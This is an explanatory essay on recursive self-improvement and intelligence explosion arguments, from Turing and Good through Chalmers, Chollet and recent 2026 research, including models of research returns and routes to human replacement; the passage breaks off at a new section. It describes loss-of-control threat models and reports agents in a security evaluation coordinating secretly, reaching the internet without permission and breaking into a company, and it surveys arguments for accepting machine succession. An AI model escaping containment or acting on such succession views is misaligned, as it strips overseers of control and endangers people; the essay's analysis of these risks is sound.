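# Self-improving AI, rapid growth in machine intelligence, and what AI researchers think of humanity being replaced

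## What is the argument, and what would it mean to be replaced?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building their successors. If the process sped up enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less, the result would be an intelligence explosion. For decades the idea was discussed mainly by a few mathematicians and philosophers and in science fiction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI companies that now aim to automate AI research and development. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

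People often pair the idea of rapid self-improvement with the idea that machines far more capable than people would take humanity's place. Some AI researchers expect this, and a few say it would be acceptable or good. Whether machines can improve themselves quickly and whether they would then displace people are separate questions. Evidence on one settles little about the other, and neither settles whether people should object to being replaced.

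### Where the argument comes from

Alan Turing gave an early version of the argument in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. If thinking machines were possible, he said, intellectuals would fear for their jobs, and the machines would soon outstrip human powers because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, citing Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants have banned machines for fear that machines would overtake them. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's remarks from 1951, that even if people kept the machines subservient by cutting the power "at strategic moments", they should still feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

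I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added to Turing's passage the idea of machines building other machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, argued that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

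The widely cited version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defines as one that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good writes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

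Good also estimated the machine's value. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, for the machine. He added that the value could be positive or negative, because the machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it "redundant". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which suggests that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but is not evidence about what would follow once somebody had one.

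### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Intelligence has mechanisms that people can understand, or at least reproduce.
2. Engineers can scale up a machine that has those mechanisms, by making it larger or faster or by running many copies.
3. Designing AI is itself an intellectual task.
4. So a capable enough machine can design a better one.
5. The gains from each round compound faster than the difficulty of the next round grows.
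6. Machines far more capable than people could displace them.

Critics have a point when they say that nobody really understands intelligence, but this does not defeat premise 1, which says "or at least reproduce" and so does not depend on full understanding. Good wrote that designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he spent much of his paper on a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning. But he also expected the first machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, which would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does and would handle a good deal that its designers had not worked out. Today's AI systems were developed in a way closer to the second.

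Good offered less support for scaling. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, without giving a calculation, that if people could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

The step from premise 3 to premise 4 seems true almost by definition. People built the first machine, so a machine that is better than people at every intellectual task is also better at building machines. There is a small gap, because large organisations with laboratories and budgets build AI systems, and a machine could outdo any single person without outdoing the organisation. Running many copies of the machine would help to close this gap. The present version of the argument also requires less than Good's did,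 since the machine only has to surpass people at AI research. Chan and colleagues think that AI companies may well automate that work before most other kinds, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because the companies hold plenty of data on how they do it themselves.

Premise 5 is the one Good skips over when he writes "unquestionably." A machine that can design a better machine might make one that is only slightly better, or take a long time to do it. Suppose the first round makes a system 10 percent more capable, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine would design a better one, forever, but none would be more than about 21 percent more capable than the original system. Whether the gains in real AI research shrink like this or grow depends on the returns to research effort, which is roughly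 how much progress each further doubling of effort produces.

### What counts as self-improvement

Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He was not much troubled by this, writing that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Improving oneself and designing a successor are different activities, but researchers now use "self-improvement" for both, and for something more modest. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the vocabulary lumps together very different ambitions.

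In the most limited form of self-improvement, a system drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change, and the improvement is lost when the task ends.

A system can also change itself in a way that lasts. It may train on data or rewards that it has generated, which alters its weights. Or it may rewrite its harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn a model into an agent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the strictest form of this, the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that may rewrite any part of its own code if it can first prove the change beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent working system, instead tests each change in practice and keeps an archive of variant agents from which later versions can branch. *A Survey on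 Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cautions that self-modifying agents may still rely on a fixed procedure for proposing and judging changes, in which case the agent gets better at its tasks while the process that improves it stays the same. A system that does alter this process may not make it better. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a distinction between a revision that only controls the next round of improvement and one that yields better successors on a comparable budget, under independent assessment.

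Another form of self-improvement is AI that does the research behind its successor, from proposing ideas and writing the code to running the experiments and training the next model. The successor might share no code or weights with the system that built it, so the "self" in "self-improvement" is a little misleading. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains it as purely structural, meaning that the process feeds back into itself without any machine having to modify its own workings.

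The present debate is about this kind, AI research automation. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective workforce that does AI research, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They focus on software because a company can put an improved system back to work almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A software-driven intelligence explosion would be one that came from better algorithms, data and methods, without more or better chips.

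AI use in research forms a self-improvement loop when the gains make the research itself more efficient, and a good deal of current use falls short of that. If an AI system finds a faster way to train models, the models become cheaper, but the research process that found it may be no more efficient. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes this point about much of the existing work.

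People also differ on how far humans must withdraw from AI research for there to be an intelligence explosion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and gave them a definition in which the process, past a certain point, sustains itself without needing human intervention. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its pace alone. If a company's AI systems did nearly all the research while people still chose its direction, this might meet Chan and colleagues' definition but not the other. Researchers who disagree about whether an explosion is coming may therefore have different events in mind.

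Chen and colleagues also distinguish between systems that improve against a fixed outside standard and systems that rewrite the standard as well. Nearly all the papers in their survey study systems with a fixed standard. This is weak evidence that an intelligence explosion is remote, because the survey covers only published papers, and the most advanced work happens inside companies that choose what to publish. AI systems could also take over most of AI research while people still decided what counts as a better model.

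### Ways of being replaced

Replacement means that machines take humanity's place, whether humans die out or only stop deciding what happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilization goes. Any of these outcomes counts as replacement only if machines take over. A collapse that left nobody in charge would not count, nor would a plague that killed everyone and left the data centres shut down. A dictator using AI to make his rule permanent would be a disaster, but not replacement, because a human would still be deciding.

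The most familiar route to replacement is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend and people cannot stop them. Resources and continued operation are useful for many goals, so a system might seek them without malice, even in pursuit of a mundane goal, although Sienicki and Sienicki add that not every capable system must behave this way. Chan and colleagues connect the danger to research automation. As people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunity and the expertise to catch problems, and a system with the wrong aims could corrupt the development of its successors. At the extreme, they write, the result could be the marginalization or extinction of humanity. As a small, real example of AI systems escaping their limits, they cite about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security evaluations in isolation from one another.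 The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, but it falls far short of showing that machines could hold power against determined human opposition.

Speed matters here, and Sienicki and Sienicki write the reason as a formula:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

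C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. If capability grows faster than control, the gap G between them widens, and an intelligence explosion would make capability grow very fast. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and a widening gap may still leave a safe margin. The formula expresses a concern and does not give a probability.

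People might also hand over power deliberately. A government or a majority of voters could decide that machines would rule better, or that they deserve the future more, and give them authority with no intention of taking it back. Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that humanity should want it to take over. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. People who delegate work to machines have not handed over power in this sense as long as they keep the right to decide and a working way to replace the machines.

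Gradual economic displacement can happen without a rebellion or a decision to replace people. Good's word "redundant" fits this route better than the others. Firms and public offices give one task after another to machines because the machines do it better or more cheaply. Each choice is sensible and reversible at the time. Together, though, these choices make institutions less dependent on ordinary people's work and cooperation, which is a large part of why institutions pay attention to them. Chan and colleagues touch on this when they warn that automating key state functions could reduce the human buy-in needed to seize power. Sienicki and Sienicki trace a similar path from the transfer of authority, through the erosion of human agency, to the loss of any realistic means of restoring it. There may be no single incident to point to afterwards.

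Of these routes, only loss of control depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Firms could displace people, or voters could hand over authority, during a century of steady progress with no intelligence explosion. Showing that the gains from self-improvement fade would therefore weaken the case for a sudden takeover but leave the case for the slower routes about as strong as before. An intelligence explosion could also happen without humans being replaced, if the machines stayed docile, in Good's sense, and people stayed in charge.

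### Expecting, accepting and welcoming

Expecting replacement means thinking it likely, accepting it means thinking it permissible and not trying to prevent it, and welcoming it means preferring it to a future in which humans keep making the decisions. Successionism is the view that replacement by machines is acceptable or desirable, so it includes accepting and welcoming replacement but not merely expecting it.

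Suppose an interviewer asks Elena, a researcher who trains language models, how likely it is that machines will run the world by 2100. She says 60 percent, because she thinks AI will take over the work of improving AI and competition will keep anyone from stopping it. Asked whether that would be acceptable, she says no, because nobody has consented to it, and she would vote for a treaty to prevent it. Asked whether it would be good, she says she hopes her forecast is wrong. A newspaper could truthfully report that a leading AI researcher expects machines to replace humanity, and many readers would mistake her for an enthusiast.

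Suppose Elena changes her mind on one point and decides that a handover would be legitimate if a large majority voted for it. She then accepts replacement on that condition, though she may still be sorry to see it happen. Her forecast need not change. She could even come to think that machine successors would be very good while lowering her forecast to 2 percent.

In ordinary speech, "accept" can mean either believing that something will happen or approving of it. Someone who says "I accept that this is coming" has usually just stopped disputing the forecast, so it would be a mistake to count her in a survey as approving.

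The founding texts mostly make predictions and don't seem to welcome the replacement of humanity. Turing thought that people would have to expect machines to take control, and in another remark from 1951 he called the prospect a danger that "can give us anxiety". Good expected an intelligence explosion and wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon, but for the sake of human survival.

Of the 25 researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues in August and September 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. We can't infer from this how many of them expect humanity to be replaced, because a person can call a risk severe and still think it improbable. The concerns these researchers raised most often were the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view, and both could happen with humans still firmly in charge.

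## Would understanding intelligence let machines scale it up?

Knowing how something works doesn't always let people make more of it. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how the sun fuses hydrogen, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station. If intelligence is different, it's probably because of what happens to a mind once it runs on a computer.

### What a digital mind could do that a brain cannot

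In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton points out that every child has to learn about the world afresh, while people could hope to teach a digital intelligence once and copy the result into the next one. A trained neural network is a file of numbers, so its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow, and each copy starts with everything the original learned in training.

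Faster hardware would also let a digital mind think faster, and brains can't be sped up this way. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines speeding up the brains of AI researchers a thousandfold. He expects progress to speed up by perhaps 50 times, because the researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on ordinary computers. These figures are guesses, but even the smaller one would be a large gain.

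Engineers can give a digital mind more memory, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull. They can also retrain it or alter its code, and restore the old version if the change goes badly. Copies that have learned different things could, in principle, pool what they learned. Sutton worries about this last ability more than enthusiasts usually do. He warns that a mind that absorbs a lot of material from one of its copies might also take in viruses or hidden goals, and that "you can lose your mind this way". A more mundane difficulty is that training a network on something new often damages what it already knew.

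Copying a machine or speeding it up mostly multiplies the intelligence it already has, and a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher might not match one good one. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves on an online forum. He blames the slowness of human speech for their failure to combine their efforts. Machines could exchange far more information, but that doesn't mean they would reason better together.

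Most of these advantages require no understanding of how the mind works. Anyone can copy a file without knowing what is in it. Editing is the main exception, since changing one belief or aim requires knowing where to find it.

### Chalmers's extendible method

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the step from some intelligence to much more its most careful statement. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

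1. People will build AI within the next few centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within centuries, give or take.

Every line of Chalmers's argument holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a war that halts research. That condition and those timescales make the claim much more cautious than what most people associate with the word "singularity".

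Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster, though he concedes that evolution might have needed an enormous amount of luck. Some philosophers would object that a simulated brain might not understand anything or be conscious. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, which seems fair, because a machine that behaved like a brilliant engineer would do the same work even if it understood nothing and wasn't conscious.

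Premise 2 depends on how people make the first AI. An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If such a method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend it and produce AI+. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproduction. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because simulating an average person more accurately doesn't make the simulation more intelligent than that person. Machine learning seems extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. Someone who rejects the premise would have to hold that humans are at or near a limit, either on how intelligent a system can be or on what we can build. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans were at such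 a limit.

Premise 3 relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G be a system's design ability, and suppose that each system can build a successor with at least δ times its own G, where δ is greater than 1. After n generations,

G(AI_n) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI_0)

where AI_0 is us. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations. If each gain is only half the one before, it never comes, and Chalmers himself names such diminishing returns as a way the thesis might fail. He replies that small differences in design ability can make large differences in what gets designed, such as the difference between Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing of the kind. This doesn't prove very much. Turing drew on mathematics and electronics that other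 people had supplied, so the example doesn't tell us how much of the result came from his extra ability.

The argument does not require a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject such a scale and expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. Chalmers had already allowed for this by letting G stand for something narrower, such as programming ability. Programming ability might then grow rapidly on its own, and whether scientific or political ability rose with it would depend on how closely the abilities are connected. If the other abilities did not rise, that would be what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle, and he leaves open how strong the connection is.

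Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean something that stops a system from using an ability it has to create intelligence. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might not want to build AI+, governments might prevent it by force, or an AI+ might decline to build a successor that would not serve its interests. When Chalmers raised the possibility of prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, for fear that a foreign power would build it first. He still thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. Diminishing returns and ceilings on intelligence are not defeaters, because if either applied, the system would lack the ability and a premise of his argument would be false.

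### Getting more without understanding it

An extendible method has to be easy to improve, but the definition doesn't require anyone to understand the intelligence it produces. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that trying to build in such understanding has usually held AI back. Researchers in computer chess wanted programs to use human insight into the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton says that human knowledge helped at first in each case, but progress then levelled off, while general methods kept improving as computation became cheaper. He concludes that designers should build in only methods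 that let a machine discover things for itself.

Sutton also predicts that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, and he makes this a step in his argument that machines will succeed us. The two positions are compatible if researchers come to understand how a system learns rather than the endless detail of what it has learned. He told Patel that the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70. He thinks today's large language models do not fully follow it because they depend so heavily on text that people wrote, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

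The right kind of knowledge can still save a great deal of computation. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) built a program with no neural network, using a few principles from cognitive science. It scored 13.33 percent on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best score in that year's competition as 24.03 percent, on a private set of puzzles. Case and Danger's program is far behind the best systems, and they don't want the field to go back to such methods, but combining it with the winning neural system gave a better result than either achieved alone.

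The strongest evidence that capability can grow without much understanding comes from scaling laws. These are regularities that relate a model's error to the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of compute, meaning the hardware and processing time that go into training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the error followed a power law:

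L = a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. For compute, they found b to be about 0.05. If a model has a loss of 3.0, ten times the compute lowers it to 3.0 × 10^(−0.05), or about 2.67, a drop of 11 percent. Another tenfold increase lowers it to about 2.38. Halving the original loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

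So a developer can predict how much a larger model will gain before paying for it, and can also predict that each further gain will cost far more than the last. The formula doesn't explain why the loss falls or show which new abilities will come with a given fall. A small improvement in the model's predictions can matter a great deal if it includes getting the last step of a proof right.

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, have made real progress, but their understanding is well behind what engineers can build. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to get the last digit exactly. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the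 method taught in school. The researchers' tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what was going on in the model. Anthropic had already built and released Haiku, a small commercial model, without knowing how it did addition.

Whether more compute means more intelligence depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Muehlhauser (2012) takes intelligence to be optimization power divided by the resources used. By that definition, a machine that solves twice as many problems with a million times the hardware has become less intelligent. This hardly matters to whether machines could outdo people, as long as somebody is willing to pay for the hardware.

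### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argues that a mind is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture. Improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He points out that children who grow up in the wild don't develop normal human intelligence, and that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. He also argues that most of what we call human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his observation that, of the billions of human brains so far, none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Chollet thinks civilization may eventually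 do so, but that the resulting machine, like a person, would be unable to repeat the achievement alone and would become one more contributor to a slow collective process.

Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky makes the good point that this average gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, and we don't live in one of those. His example is a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The rule is useful wherever coins have biases, though not in a world of pure noise. Some methods work across a much wider range of real situations than others, and "general intelligence" need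 not mean more than that.

The argument from exceptional people is weak too. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, nor did it run ten thousand times faster. Humans differ much less from each other than they do from chimpanzees, and we could not have learned what humans can do from the best chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to the argument from culture is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the accumulated human knowledge of Go in three days by playing against itself. It shows that a machine can sometimes do without a long tradition. But a machine can't learn how a new drug affects the liver by playing against itself. Go is unusually well suited to this method because the rules can be fully programmed, the machine can play millions of games, and every game has a clear winner.

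Developers train large language models on an enormous quantity of human writing, which also complicates the feral-child comparison. Chollet could say that this proves his point, since the models depend on culture. But the training also gives each new model, and every copy of it, a good part of that culture from the start.

Chollet's objection therefore works best against a single isolated AI, and few people now expect an intelligence explosion to look like that. A company that automated its research would run many copies of a model, which could use tools, data and one another's results. This would be closer to a civilization than to a single brain, and Yudkowsky says he doesn't see what the word "individual" adds to Chollet's argument. Chollet's point about the environment holds up better. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, gives a current version of it in Live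 Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026). He calls the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense", arguing that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. That is a serious reason to expect delays, but not to think the process impossible, because companies already supply their AI systems with hardware and tests.

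### What the ARC-AGI scores show

Chollet has done more than most critics to make his view testable. In The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. His ARC-AGI tests, which began in 2019, consist of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. For several years the results supported his view, as models grew enormously while their scores barely moved. On ARC-AGI-2, both GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 scored 0 percent.

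ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaced static puzzles with small interactive games that come with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which divides the number of actions a competent first-time human player needed by the number the machine took, and squares the result. A machine that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1 percent for that level, so a machine can score low by solving games slowly as well as by failing them. At the launch, humans had solved every game and the best frontier model scored 0.37 percent. Chollet said at the time, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general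 intelligence (AGI).

Performance improved rapidly within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The higher score came from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. With that harness and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. The foundation had expected humans to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

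One advantage of digital minds is that changing how a system remembers can greatly improve what it does, with no change to the trained network. The gap between Astra's scores with and without its second harness is better evidence for this than for Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, which is too harsh. A harness can certainly account for a high score, as when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game for which people had built it a special harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. But Astra's second harness manages memory and contains no solutions to particular games, and 62.7 percent without it was still a record.

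These results are strong evidence against Chollet's claim that machine intelligence is "hyper specialized", though the claim fairly described the systems of 2017. They don't show that scale produced the gain, since better training methods or practice on similar games could also have contributed. They also provide little evidence about his deeper objection about environment and culture, which concerns problems where the evidence is scattered across laboratories and takes months to collect. In ARC-AGI-3, everything a player needs to discover is inside a small game with fixed rules, where an experiment takes one move. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it is still working out how to test for recursive self-improvement.

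### Science or engineering

As a scientific claim, "once understood, it scales" would mean that people could use a theory of intelligence to make more of it. Nobody has such a theory, but AI has become more capable without one, much as farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

The claim is more convincing as one about engineering, namely that once people have a method that produces some intelligence, they can usually improve the method, scale it up and copy the results. This is close to Chalmers's second premise, and progress over the past decade supports it well, at least for tasks with clear measures of success. But without a theory that explains an engineering trend, people can't predict where it will stop. Wheat breeders could not have worked out a field's maximum yield from past harvests, and a scaling law that has held over a millionfold range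 of compute might fail over the next hundredfold.

Understanding intelligence would still be useful, because people who can scale up a system without understanding how it works will find it hard to check its goals. It might also speed up development. Sutton expects that designers who know how an intelligence works will be able to change it in ways, and at speeds, that are not possible now.

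## When does self-improvement accelerate, and when does it fade?

AI systems that do AI research could improve faster and faster, or more and more slowly. Each improvement gives them more capacity for research. But researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, so the next improvement takes more work. Good wrote as if the extra capacity would always outweigh the extra work. In the simplest mathematical model of the process, whether improvement speeds up or slows down depends on a single number.

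### A simple model

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a company can get from a fixed set of computers. If S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. Suppose that

S = R^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research effort. It is the number of times that efficiency, S, doubles when total research effort, R, doubles once. If r is 1, doubling the effort doubles efficiency. If r is 2, it quadruples efficiency, and if r is 0.5, it raises efficiency by 41 percent.

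Before automation, R grows as fast as companies can hire people. After full automation, AI systems supply all the effort, and the number of them that the company can run depends on S. Effort then accumulates at a rate proportional to efficiency:

dR/dt = c × S

where c is a constant.

To double S, the company has to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the company also has twice as many AI researchers as it had at the same stage of the previous doubling, which halves the time. So each doubling takes

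2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If r is 0.8, each doubling needs about 2.38 times as much effort as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes 1.19 times as long. If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort and takes 0.89 times as long. The table gives results for several values of r, with total times in multiples of the first doubling time.

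| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Time to infinite S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

When r is below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop. With r at 0.8, efficiency eventually grows roughly as the fourth power of time. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but efficiency still passes any given level in the end.

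The infinities in the last column come from adding up a series. If the first doubling takes a time T, and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, with q less than 1, then all the doublings together take

T + qT + q²T + … = T/(1 − q)

For r = 1.2, q is about 0.891 and the total is about 9.2 T. For r = 1.9, the total is about 3.6 T. If the first doubling took six months, S would become infinite after about four and a half years for r = 1.2 and about 21 months for r = 1.9.

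A finite set of computers can't do infinite work, so the model has to fail before then. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. They also note that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, however many researchers there are, and that the evidence for equations of this kind comes from growth of a few percent a year. The model is more useful for predicting the first several doublings than later ones.

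### Estimating r from past progress

Estimating r is easy in principle. If research effort in a field doubles twice while efficiency doubles three times, r is about 1.5. But both effort and efficiency are hard to measure well.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from historical data on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, so in all three fields the best guess is that fully automated research would accelerate. But the 90 percent credible intervals, which have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value if the model is right, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies wholly above 1. In the simple model, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before at the low end of the widest interval, and about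 two-thirds as long at the high end.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the different people who had published papers in a field. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful, but a broader count would include many people who contributed nothing. Chan and colleagues note that the error could go in either direction.

A more serious problem is that computing power grew very quickly over the same years. Some software improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers who credit all of that gain to software will overestimate what software could do with a fixed set of computers. This would push up the estimates in all three fields, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

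Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most leave out the improvements developers make after a model's main training, such as better tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, which may undervalue gains in ability.

It is also unclear how to measure S. The model requires the number of AI researchers a company can run, but the estimates use training efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to train an AI to a given standard. More efficient training may give a company better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the number of researchers is proportional to training efficiency, and call this assumption potentially questionable. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. That seems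 right. The evidence favours an r above 1, but too weakly to rely on.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use the same estimates to calculate how soon progress would become ten times as fast. Their model separates two effects that r combines. The first, λ, describes how much the pace rises when more researchers work at the same time, and the second, β, describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Then r = λ/β, and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to

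S^(λ − β)

Averaging across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency from software alone. The total is then

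4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 17 months begin when AI research becomes fully automatic. The calculation assumes that r stays constant through nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, and that nothing else slows progress. It is also sensitive to λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce overnight would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, and Chan and colleagues list this duplication as one of the things that hold research back. With the same r but λ at 1, as in the simple model, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. With λ at 0.6, which allows for much more duplication, it would take about three years. Progress would still accelerate in that case, but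 a government might have twice as long to respond.

### The initial jump

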